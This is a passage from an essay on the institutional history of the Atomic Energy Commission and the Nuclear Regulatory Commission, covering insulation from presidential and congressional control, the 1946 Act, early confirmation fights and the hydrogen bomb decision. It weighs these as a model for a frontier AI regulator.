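# The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as Insulated Regulators, and What They Show for Frontier AI

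## What an insulated regulator is, and why nuclear technology is strategic

The United States has controlled civilian nuclear technology since the 1940s through two federal agencies, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under civilian control, and in 1954 made it responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and transferred its regulatory role to the NRC, which began operating on 19 January 1975, according to the NRC's *Our History*. The NRC is an independent regulatory commission, a multi-member agency that Congress tried to shield from direct presidential control.

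Some advocates of a federal regulator for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have proposed modeling it on the NRC. Whether the NRC is worth copying depends on how well insulation protected the regulators, which varied a good deal between periods, and on what they did under that protection.

### Fissile material, enrichment and reactors

When a neutron strikes an atom of fissile material, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms. A reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to make steam that drives a generator. A bomb lets the reaction grow uncontrolled in a tiny fraction of a second. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and either can be used in reactors or bombs.

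Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. An ideal plant that started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and lost none of the 7 would remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 per cent. It would remove only about 148 more to reach 90 per cent. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has therefore done most of the separation that a uranium bomb requires.

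Reactors also provide a route to a bomb, because some of the uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can extract from the used fuel. A government with a nuclear power programme therefore has much of the equipment, skill and material needed for a weapons programme, even if it does not want one, and other governments watch it for that reason. The NRC's history records growing concern from the 1970s that terrorists, or states seeking bombs, might get hold of civilian nuclear material.

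The other danger is an accident. Splitting atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor core that loses its cooling can melt. About half of the core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A nuclear regulator has to guard against both theft and meltdown, and it cannot publish much of what it knows about theft.

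### The levers of insulation

Insulation is the set of legal and practical barriers between a regulator and those who want to direct it: the President, Congress and the industry. Metzger (2011) observes in *Designing Agency Independence* that how to build these barriers depends on what the agency is supposed to be independent from. American lawyers have usually considered only the President, and have classed agencies as "independent" or "executive" by whether the President can dismiss their heads without cause. Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz object to this two-way division in *The False Dichotomy of Agency Independence* (The Regulatory Review, 2014). They count seven structural features that affect independence, add practical ones such as how much attention a President has to spare, and place agencies along a continuum.

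At-will removal means that the President can dismiss an official without giving a reason. For-cause removal protection is a statutory rule that allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and not for a disagreement over policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) adds that a fixed term without such a rule may inhibit a President from dismissing someone but does not prevent it. Without the rule, the President has more power over the agency. The NRC's statute includes the rule, but its legal footing has been weak since the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud.

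*Establishment and transfers*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets up the NRC, contains the other terms of membership. The President nominates five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Shortening the terms, letting them all end together or dropping the party limit would also give the President more influence over the commission. The limits on appointment are weaker for the chairman, whom the President alone chooses from among the members and can replace at any time. The chairman supervises the staff and directs spending, within policies that the full commission sets. A new President can therefore change who runs the agency on the first day without changing any of the commission's members.

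The Senate also has power over the NRC, which needs three members present to do business. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that senators can stop a commission with such a quorum rule from acting by not confirming anyone.

The White House and Congress can also reward or punish the NRC each year through its budget, which the President's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews before Congress votes on it. Some agencies avoid this by funding themselves with fees they can spend without yearly approval. That weakens the influence of the White House and Congress, but it also makes the regulator's income depend on the firms it regulates, which is a drawback if the goal was to insulate it from industry.

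The White House reviews rules through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB. Presidents since Reagan have required executive agencies to send OIRA their significant rules before issuing them. Independent commissions were long exempt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Review of Independent Regulatory Commission Rulemaking* explains, until an executive order of February 2025 extended the review to many of them. The change lets the President influence those commissions' rules while they are still drafts, without dismissing anyone.

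The wording of the mandate also affects who holds power over the regulator's decisions. Every NRC licence must meet a standard of "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which leaves the commission to decide how safe is safe enough. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* quotes a federal appeals judge who in 1968 called the scheme "virtually unique" in the breadth of responsibility it gave the agency. Vague wording favours the commissioners while their seats are secure, but favours whoever can dismiss them once that security is gone. Precise wording moves power back to Congress, which wrote it, and gives judges a clearer standard to enforce. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that rules fixed for a set period could partly replace protection from arbitrary dismissal.

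Congress can also pressure a regulator through hearings and new statutes. It once forced the NRC to withdraw a policy on risks too small to regulate, which Stein cites as evidence that the commission was never wholly independent. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes a typical pattern in which the President gains influence when congressional oversight weakens, and vice versa. An exception occurs when neither the White House nor Congress has time for an agency. Its staff then gain freedom, and so does the industry, which has a strong incentive to keep paying attention.

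Finally, courts affect an agency's power through how closely they review its decisions. The Niskanen Center recounts that in the 1960s and 1970s, liberal lawyers lost faith in agencies as disinterested experts and came to see close judicial review as a defence against favours to powerful interests. Lighter review strengthens the agency and whoever directs it, while heavier review strengthens anyone who can afford to sue, which can include a neighbour of the plant or the company that owns it.

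Most of these barriers limit the White House's influence over a commission. The NRC's statute also bars members from holding any other job or business while they serve, but a commission with every protection from the President could still hear mostly from the companies it licenses.

### Staggered terms: a worked example

One of the NRC's five terms ends each 30 June. Congress staggered them by giving the first members terms of one, two, three, four and five years. If a President takes office on 20 January, no member resigns or dies, and the President removes no one, the first seat opens after about 5 months, the second after about 17 and the third after about 29. The President's own appointees therefore cannot form a majority until the third year of the presidential term. The last seat opens after about 53 months, in the next presidential term.

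An early resignation helps the President without changing the cycle of terms, because the replacement serves only the rest of the old term. Slow Senate confirmation pushes all these dates back.

The President's party can gain control sooner because of the party limit on seats, which also protects the minority. No party may hold more than three seats, so a full commission drawn from the two main parties already has at least two members from the new President's party, which needs at most one more for a majority. It gains that majority after 5 months if the first seat to open belongs to the other party, and after 29 months if the President's two allies hold the terms that end first.

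If the President can remove members at will, the timing of their terms no longer matters. The President can dismiss three members at once and replace them as fast as the Senate confirms successors, but the remaining two lack a quorum and cannot make decisions until the Senate confirms at least one. Dismissing one member from the other party and confirming one successor is enough to produce a party majority, and the four remaining members can keep business moving in the meantime.

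The President's power to dismiss officials may weaken their independence even if it is never used. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that first upheld the FTC's protection, the justices reasoned that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Trump v. Slaughter*, argued that the rest of the structure also depends on the removal rule. Without it, a President can get round the party limit by firing the other party's members, and can end a long term on any day. The arithmetic above supports her on terms and party limits, but Senate consent, the quorum, the wording of the statute and review by courts still bind a commission whose members serve at will.

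### Two ways for a regulator to fail

Regulatory capture is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public purpose in its statute, so a single lenient decision, or one the industry happens to like, is not capture. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, names fear of capture as a frequent reason for creating independent agencies. Their designers hope that distance will protect the general public where the pressure comes mainly from one side. Nuclear licensing somewhat fits this description, because a handful of companies have a large stake in each decision, while most members of the public have a small stake in all of them.

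A regulator can also fail by blocking what it should permit, either by refusing an application or by delaying it until the applicant gives up. The NRC's history describes the AEC's staff as trying to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth. Wrongly blocking a reactor gets less attention than an accident, which has victims and is quickly investigated, because hardly anyone notices when a sound reactor is never built.

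A regulator can be both captured by industry and obstructive, so evidence of one failure does not rule out the other. Its staff can excuse an old plant from an expensive repair while they spend years on questions about a new design, and the owners of old plants may not mind, since slow licensing keeps competitors away. Delay by itself is not strictness, because years of paperwork can leave a design no safer than it was.

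The charges of capture and obstruction therefore need separate evidence. Evidence of capture would be cases in which safety conflicted with the industry's interest and the regulator repeatedly sided with the industry. A clean accident record does not rule out capture, because careful operators or good luck could also produce one. Evidence of obstruction would be applications that met the standard but still stalled or failed. A long stretch without new reactors is only weak evidence of obstruction, since utilities also stop ordering plants when construction costs rise or demand for electricity falls.

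### Steady expertise and democratic accountability

Supporters of insulation argue that officials make better and longer-lasting technical decisions when they do not fear for their jobs. Sotomayor's dissent lists the management of nuclear energy first among the functions that Congress and past Presidents chose to keep at some distance from partisan politics. The argument suits reactors well because a plant runs for decades, through many administrations, and both its owner and its neighbours can plan better if the safety rules do not change with every election.

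That is largely a claim of fact, and the best evidence on it is discouraging. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) surveyed 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives across the federal government in 2014 and 2020. They found that independent agencies were less influential than executive agencies, no more expert, and not especially insulated or stable. They concluded that staggered terms, for-cause removal and party balance rarely do what their designers intended, and that little would change if the Supreme Court struck these protections down.

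The finding deserves weight, but that last inference seems too quick. The surveys recorded what officials thought of their agencies, not the quality of particular decisions, and they covered the whole government, so they provide little evidence about the NRC. Both also came before 2025, when President Trump began dismissing protected commissioners in large numbers, so they cannot show how members behave without that protection.

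The argument against insulation is about who is accountable for a decision. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoned that when one elected President is in charge, voters know whom to credit, blame or fire, but when power is spread among protected officials, voters can't tell who is responsible. Showing that insulated agencies make better decisions would not fully answer him, because his point is partly about who has the right to decide. Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He noted that agencies such as the FTC also write binding rules and judge cases, and that the President now controls those powers too.

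Roberts also argued that insulating an agency from the President often just makes it more obedient to Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who by 2026 was on the Court and among the dissenters. The AEC is a good test of this claim because, throughout its existence, it was overseen by a single powerful joint committee of the House and Senate that dealt only with atomic energy.

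## Congress chooses a civilian commission, 1945–1946

When the Second World War ended, the Army still ran the whole American atomic programme through the Manhattan Engineer District, which had built the bomb under General Leslie Groves. Congress took a year to decide who should run the programme in peacetime, and argued much more about the generals' role than the President's. The Army lost command of the programme, but the President kept the power to make the most important decisions.

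### The May–Johnson bill

The Nuclear Museum credits the War Department with the original draft of the atomic energy bill, which reached President Truman shortly after the armistice through the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on atomic policy. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored the bill in Congress, and on 3 October 1945 Truman asked for its speedy passage. It isn't clear how carefully his administration had reviewed it. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the wartime programme, reports that the affected agencies had approved the draft, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had done so. The second account would make it easier to understand why Truman dropped the bill within a few months.

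The bill set up a part-time commission, but a full-time administrator and deputy would have run the programme. Both were supposed to be civilians, but the bill allowed exceptions, which opponents saw as a way for the Army to stay in charge. Their suspicion seems reasonable. Part-time commissioners would have depended on the administrator for nearly everything they knew, so a general in that post could have kept control of the programme even if every commissioner was a civilian.

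Groves testified for the bill in the House, along with Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. They argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists who had worked in the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, they objected that it kept nuclear research under military control, and wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago enlisted Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, who complained that the bill amounted to a judgement on how scientists could best do research. None of these complaints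 concerned whether a President could dismiss a commissioner.

### McMahon's substitute and the Vandenberg amendment

Support for the May–Johnson bill declined during the autumn, and Truman withdrew his. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, tried to set up a joint House-Senate committee on atomic energy and failed. Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, got the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy with himself as chairman. He held daily hearings and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December 1945. It cut the number of commissioners to five and made the job full-time, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Groves opposed the bill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, he thought that its security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that a part-time commission would attract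 more eminent people.

The scientists now had a bill to campaign for. The Federation of American Scientists rallied support, and Alfred Friendly wrote a long run of front-page stories in the *Washington Post*, but this was not enough. According to *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the second volume of the AEC's official history, the Senate hearings were losing momentum in early 1946 until Vandenberg and his fellow Republican Eugene Millikin rewrote major sections of the bill to their satisfaction and carried it through the conference between the two houses. Vandenberg and Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, had worked out the compromise that saved the bill.

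Supporters of a civilian commission had to accept the Vandenberg amendment, which created a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members and set their number. The commission had to consult the committee on anything the committee considered related to military applications, including bomb development, the allocation of material for military research and the control of weapons information. If the committee thought the commission was acting, or failing to act, in a way that harmed the services, it could complain to the two secretaries. If either secretary agreed, he could take the dispute to the President, whose decision was final.

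Some scientists protested against the amendment, but it gave the armed services less than they had wanted. The committee could obtain information and appeal the commission's decisions, but it could not vote in the commission or veto its actions. The amendment also brought the President into every serious dispute between the commission and the military.

The Senate passed the bill without a recorded vote on 1 June 1946, and the House passed its version 265 to 79 on 20 July, according to Surf Wiki's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, another copy of the Wikipedia article. Truman signed the Act on 1 August.

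### Commissioners and staff

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) set up the AEC much as the NRC is set up today, with some differences. The President appointed five members with the Senate's consent and chose one as chairman. Three made a quorum. Members could hold no other job, which ruled out the part-time commissioners Groves wanted. The removal clause gave them the same for-cause protection as members of the FTC. The parallel was imperfect, because the FTC mostly investigated companies and judged cases, while the AEC would mainly manufacture bombs and the material for them.

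Congress gave the first commission a trial period before staggered terms began. All five original terms ended on 1 August 1948, two years after the Act became law and three months before a presidential election. The next five terms would end one at a time, each August from 1949 to 1953, and later terms would last five years. Congress also set no limit on how many members could belong to one party. The removal clause therefore protected the first commissioners only until August 1948, when whoever was President could nominate five members of his own party.

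The President also appointed the commission's chief executive, the general manager, with the Senate's consent. The commissioners could only make recommendations about hiring or removing him. The Act listed no grounds for his dismissal, so presumably the President could dismiss him at will. In practice, Truman's first general manager was the commission's choice. David Lilienthal, whom Truman had picked as chairman, had already asked Carroll Wilson to help organise the agency before Truman nominated Wilson in December 1946. But the law allowed a President to appoint a manager whom the commissioners did not want.

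The commission appointed a director for each division under the general manager: research, production, engineering and military application. Congress required the director of military application to be a member of the armed forces, and let him keep his military commission while he served in the civilian agency.

### Government ownership

The Act made the commission the owner of all "fissionable material" in the United States, defined as plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-235 and anything similar that the commission might add. Anyone who already owned some would receive compensation. The commission could lend material for research or medical treatment in amounts too small to make a weapon, but the government kept title.

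It also had to own every plant that produced such material, except for research facilities that could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer what they mined. Private use of atomic energy for power or industry also needed a licence. Before granting one, the commission had to report to the President on the social, economic and international effects of that use. The President had to send the report to Congress, and the commission could not grant the licence until Congress had been in session for ninety days after that.

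State ownership meant that the commission had no private owners to favour, but it still left room for regulatory capture, because the commission could hire contractors to run its plants and did. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. Groves had promised the company a new atomic laboratory when it agreed to take over the plant, and the commission inherited the promise. The Act gave the commission ways to control its contractors, including frequent inspections, compulsory reports and safety rules, but it also made the commission dependent on them for the bomb material that the President ordered.

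### Restricted data

The Act created a category of secret called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. This data was secret by default, without an official having to classify it first, and the definition was not limited to information that the government had produced.

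Anyone who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it, and otherwise a fine, up to twenty years in prison, or both. As a check, only the Attorney General could order a prosecution. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate every commission employee and everyone to whom a contractor or licensee gave access to the data.

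The Act barred the commission from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This soon caused trouble with Britain, the United States' wartime partner. By April 1947, American officials were telling the British that the Act prevented them from exchanging technical information, and the Secretary of War warned Truman that the British increasingly believed the United States was breaking its commitments.

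In the House, critics thought the bill would give away the secret of the bomb. Its sponsor replied that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, while the scientific progress that came from sharing information could last. The drafters told the commission to encourage the spread of scientific information so far as security allowed. But the bill restricted information about power generation as well as bombs, so a company that wanted to study civilian reactors would need the commission's permission to learn much about them. The restrictions would also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the commission was doing its job well.

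### The two outside committees

A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised the commission on scientific and technical matters. The President appointed them for staggered six-year terms, without Senate confirmation, and they chose their own chairman. The first chairman was Oppenheimer, and the other members included Conant, Fermi and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. All of them had worked on the wartime programme, unlike most of the commissioners. At a three-day meeting in March 1947 the committee effectively set the commission's technical priorities, with weapons work at Los Alamos first and a better process for recovering plutonium and uranium second. The committee's formal power was only to advise, but Hewlett and Duncan write that its opinions were "almost overriding" in the absence of strong leadership from the commission.

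The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the other outside body, and in time the more important one. It had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party, a kind of limit Congress had not set for the commissioners. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which could hire experts and compel witnesses to testify. The AEC would answer chiefly to this one committee, while most agencies answer to several with competing interests.

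### What the President kept

The President had to decide at least once a year how much fissile material the commission would produce. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent and direction, given at least once a year. He could order it to hand over weapons or material to the armed forces, or authorise the forces to make weapons themselves. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the President's role under the Act as authorised mediator between the civilian and military authorities, and notes that the Act contains no rules about using the weapons.

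For the first annual decision, the commissioners went to the White House on 3 April 1947 with a short report that left blank the number of available bombs. Lilienthal supplied the figure aloud, and Truman was visibly shocked at how small it was. None of the bombs was assembled. On 16 April Truman approved the year's production programme on a memorandum that also had blanks for the figures. He asked Lilienthal to write them in and keep the paper in the commission's files, because it was too sensitive for those of the White House. The President had the final say over the size of the arsenal, but he had learned how small it was from the agency he was supposed to direct.

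### Civilian control without much independence

Civilian control is different from insulation from the President, although people in 1946 had good reason to treat them as the same. A civilian department under a secretary whom the President could dismiss would have taken atomic energy away from the Army without insulating it from the White House. A board of generals with fixed terms and protection from removal would have been insulated from the White House but would have kept the programme under military control. The fight over the May–Johnson bill was about who would run the programme, and both the scientists' complaints and the Vandenberg compromise concerned the military's role.

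The 1946 Act freed the commission from the Army's orders, though the services kept a liaison committee, a right of appeal to the President and one division of the commission. The Act protected commissioners from the President mainly by limiting his power to remove them. That left them well short of independence on "the common defense and security", the subject the Act placed above all others, because the President decided how many bombs to make and could order more than the commissioners wanted without firing anyone. A commissioner who gave him unwelcome advice about weapons could at least keep his job. The removal clause mattered more for the decisions left to the commission, such as which laboratories received money, who ran the plants and what scientists could publish.

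### Why not a single head?

Both bills began with a commission, so McMahon's supporters did not have to defeat a proposal for a single director. They disagreed with Groves about how much of the work the commissioners should do themselves. His point about eminent people was reasonable. Robert Bacher, the only physicist among the first five commissioners, was busy organising a laboratory at Cornell and accepted only because he believed the commission would otherwise have no scientist. But part-time commissioners are badly placed to supervise a full-time administrator.

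The first appointments show an advantage of a board over a single director. Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government power and development agency, told senators that he had no scientific or technical background worth mentioning. That would have been an awkward admission from a sole director, but Lilienthal served with Bacher, the financier Lewis Strauss, the newspaper editor William Waymack and Sumner Pike, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

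The most explicit warnings about concentrated power came from senators who opposed Lilienthal in 1947. Homer Ferguson of Michigan argued that letting experts decide for the public's own good led first to benevolent despotism and then to tyranny. His argument favours a board over a single director, since a chairman needs two more votes to get his way. But a board would not have satisfied Ferguson, who wanted a different kind of chairman, since five experts can decide for the public as easily as one. The general manager's post was a partial concession to the case for a single executive, with one person handling administration while the commissioners settled policy together.

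### Lilienthal's confirmation as the first test

The commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947, before the Senate had confirmed any of its members. Republicans had just won control of Congress for the first time since 1933. The Senate members of the Joint Committee opened their hearings on 27 January, but the most hostile questioner was a Democrat, Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, who did not belong to the committee. Lilienthal had blocked McKellar's attempts to exercise patronage at the TVA a decade earlier, and McKellar was determined to show that Lilienthal had sheltered a Communist cell there.

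The question of the Army's role came up again on the first day. Vandenberg said it would be unacceptable if "a single closed door" kept out the military liaison committee or Congress's Joint Committee. Lilienthal was astounded at the suggestion that military representatives might attend every commission meeting. The next day Vandenberg softened his position and even hoped that members of the Joint Committee would never learn any atomic secrets, but McMahon insisted on his right to whatever information he needed. A week later Bernard Baruch, the financier who had represented the United States in the United Nations atomic talks, supported Lilienthal but had reservations about complete civilian control.

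McKellar kept up his questions for weeks. Asked whether his sympathies were "very leftist", Lilienthal replied with an unprepared defence of democracy and civil liberties that made the front pages and brought in many letters. Opposition from Republican leaders was more dangerous. Robert Taft of Ohio, a leading contender for his party's presidential nomination, called Lilienthal a "typical power-hungry bureaucrat" who was too soft on communism. Others disliked the TVA as a step towards public ownership. Vandenberg answered them by arguing that the nation had to keep atomic energy in public hands until there was an international agreement to control it, so for the time being a belief in public ownership was an asset in the job.

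Hewlett and Duncan wrote as employees of the commission and sympathise with Lilienthal, so their description of McKellar as "a mind warped by age" should be read with some caution. The votes are more reliable evidence. On 10 March the committee backed Lilienthal by 8 to 1, with John Bricker of Ohio opposed. Its Republican chairman, Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, then defended him on the Senate floor. Bricker moved to send all the nominations back to the committee and to have the FBI investigate the commissioners and their staff. As the debate widened, Taft was willing to consider a suggestion that the whole enterprise go back to the Army, and noted that the Army had finished the Panama Canal after civilians had failed. A straw poll on the night of 2 April found a slight majority for Bricker's motion. The next day Vandenberg spoke for Lilienthal, and the Senate defeated the motion by 52 to 38.

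Truman supported his nominees throughout, so the removal clause played no part in the commission's first political crisis. The pressure came from the Senate, and it did damage even though Lilienthal won. For three months the commissioners avoided speaking publicly on policy and could attend to the agency's business only occasionally, while wartime veterans and a small new staff kept the programme going. Lilienthal learned that he had won while he was in the President's office, where he had just begun to explain the commission's plan for dealing with the shortage of bombs. The Senate formally confirmed the members on 9 April.

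## Who controlled the Atomic Energy Commission in practice, 1947–1954

When Lilienthal won confirmation in April 1947, the first commissioners had less than sixteen months left in office, because the 1946 Act ended all five terms on 1 August 1948. The commissioners wanted the staggered terms that were supposed to follow. Truman agreed to renominate them all and told them to settle the terms among themselves, as he explained at a press conference transcribed by the American Presidency Project. On 20 April 1948 he nominated Lilienthal for the full five years, Pike for four, Strauss for three, Waymack for two, and Bacher, who wanted to return to physics, for one.

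Republicans controlled the Senate and hoped to win the White House in November. Taft said in a radio interview that senators would look critically at any term that outlasted the current presidency. Hickenlooper, who chaired the Joint Committee, had doubts about the commissioners but didn't want to repeat the 1947 fight. According to Hewlett and Duncan, he asked Truman to give Lilienthal the one-year term, and when Truman sent the names to the Senate unchanged, he proposed keeping all five members until 30 June 1950. His committee approved the extension by 11 votes to 5, according to United Press' *Congress Unit Approves 2-Year Atomic Terms*, and Congress passed it on the last day of the session.

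Truman signed the bill on 3 July because he could otherwise have made only temporary appointments. In his *Statement by the President* (1948), he pointed out that senators who doubted the commissioners' fitness had no reason to give them two more years. That is a fair objection, but the extension also affected who would choose their successors. Under Truman's nominations, a President who took office in January 1949 would have waited until August 1951 for a third vacancy, whereas the extension opened all five seats in June 1950.

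In *Public Law 898* (1948), Congress kept the rule that a President could dismiss a commissioner only for cause. The rule did not help the commissioners in 1948, because it protects a member only during a term and Congress sets the length of the term.

### The Joint Committee's powers

The Joint Committee was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could report legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). It sent identical reports to both chambers, which left the AEC little room to play one chamber off against the other. In the rare cases where the chambers passed different bills, the members who reconciled them also came from the committee. The committee had about twenty staff, twice the limit Congress set in 1946 for most standing committees.

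The Joint Committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" led to a dispute with the White House in March 1948. The House Un-American Activities Committee had accused Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, of being a security risk, and wanted the FBI's report on him. Truman responded by forbidding the executive branch to release personnel records, which also cut the Joint Committee off from the AEC's files. The commissioners had asked Truman to exempt the Joint Committee, and Pike told its members that "we got a bloody nose" for trying. In April Lilienthal and the Attorney General worked out a procedure that restored the Joint Committee's access, and Truman accepted it.

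The Joint Committee's right to be informed did not yet cover the most sensitive facts. In September 1949 its staff director, William Borden, was still asking for access to information on the stockpile of bombs. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed too. Senator Stuart Symington had served for years on the Armed Services Committee, but he learned how many atomic weapons the military had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

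The Joint Committee had little control over the AEC's funding at first. The 1946 Act gave the AEC a permanent authorisation, so its yearly funds depended on the Appropriations committees, and the House committee treated it like any other agency. In 1948 Representative Wigglesworth asked Lilienthal and Wilson to rank their projects by priority. They refused, saying the field was too new, and he recommended a cut, but the Senate later restored the money. Lilienthal had told Hickenlooper that if the commission could not look to the Joint Committee, it would be in "a quite impossible situation". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Joint Committee's authorisation for new construction, and by 1963 Congress had extended the requirement to everything the commission did.

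From 1951 the commission also had to submit any plan to exchange restricted data with another country to the committee and wait thirty days while Congress was in session. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, including agreements for cooperation and long-term contracts for electricity. The waiting period gave the committee time to block decisions it disliked, though it usually got its way without formally doing so. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not veto executive actions in this way, but Congress had already abolished the committee in 1977. Other committees had taken over parts of its jurisdiction in the 1970s, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause had called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

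### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 Americans learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. By then Gordon Dean and Henry Smyth had replaced Waymack and Bacher on the commission. Strauss wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission explosion to fuse heavy hydrogen and would have no theoretical limit on its power. His colleagues were slow to take up the idea, so on 5 October he described it over lunch to Admiral Sidney Souers, one of Truman's advisers. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the weapon and wanted the matter brought to him quickly.

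The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice, and eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed making it. They objected on technical grounds that the bomb would probably need large amounts of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which would use up reactor capacity, and on moral grounds that nobody could confine so large a weapon to military targets. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi, who called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge. The absent member, Seaborg, had written that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against it.

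Lilienthal took the commission's report to Truman on 9 November. He, Pike and Smyth recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and, if that failed, to go ahead with the Defense Department's approval. Later in the month Strauss urged Truman to develop the bomb at the highest priority. McMahon, who was again chairman of the Joint Committee, sent Truman a 5,000-word letter in favour of the bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it.

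Meanwhile, on 18 November, Truman had referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. This put Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, at a disadvantage. Johnson had earlier refused to let the commission, as the "producer" of weapons, help decide how many the military "consumer" needed. Smyth complained that the armed services could see all of the commission's technical information but gave it almost none of their own estimates. The commission's staff had to work out the hydrogen bomb's military value itself. Paul Fine, a staff member, concluded that unless the bombs were very large, they would damage little more area than fission weapons made with the same materials and plants.

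On 31 January 1950, Truman directed the commission, in a letter to Lilienthal (*Papers of Harry S Truman*), to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The commission and the Defense Department would jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, later wrote in the memorandum *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the letter also ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb. The order therefore went beyond a laboratory study but did not commit the government to building a stockpile. In his public announcement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Truman based the order on his responsibility as Commander in Chief. He didn't need to remove or outvote anyone. Lilienthal had already submitted his resignation in November, and Dean, who had been in the minority, later became chairman.

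Hewlett and Duncan argue that by going beyond technical objections, the weapon's opponents lost their immunity as technical advisers and exposed themselves to political attack. That seems a little unfair to the General Advisory Committee, because the commission had expressly asked it whether the nation would use such a bomb and what its military worth would be. Hewlett also acknowledged that AEC officials could alter his histories, which is a reason for caution about their judgements of the commission's internal disputes.

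### Dixon–Yates

Under the Dixon–Yates contract of 1954, two Southern utility companies, headed by Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, were to build a private steam plant to help meet the growing demand for the TVA's electricity, as Time magazine later described the plan. The contract had little to do with weapons, but the AEC was to sign it, which drew the commission into a dispute over public and private power well beyond its expertise. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the commission had entered the contract under direction. The direction came from the Eisenhower administration, which did not have to persuade the commissioners that the plan was good.

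Commissioner Thomas Murray, a Democrat, opposed the contract and clashed over it with Strauss, whom Eisenhower had made chairman in 1953. Strauss was also the President's adviser on atomic energy, so the head of a supposedly independent commission belonged to the White House circle. In January 1954 Murray had written to the White House about a decision by the commission's majority on another matter. Strauss (1954) sent Eisenhower's chief aide, Sherman Adams, a draft reply saying that the President would not wish to intervene. It isn't clear that Adams used the draft, but it shows that the chairman could help write the White House's answer when a commissioner appealed over his head.

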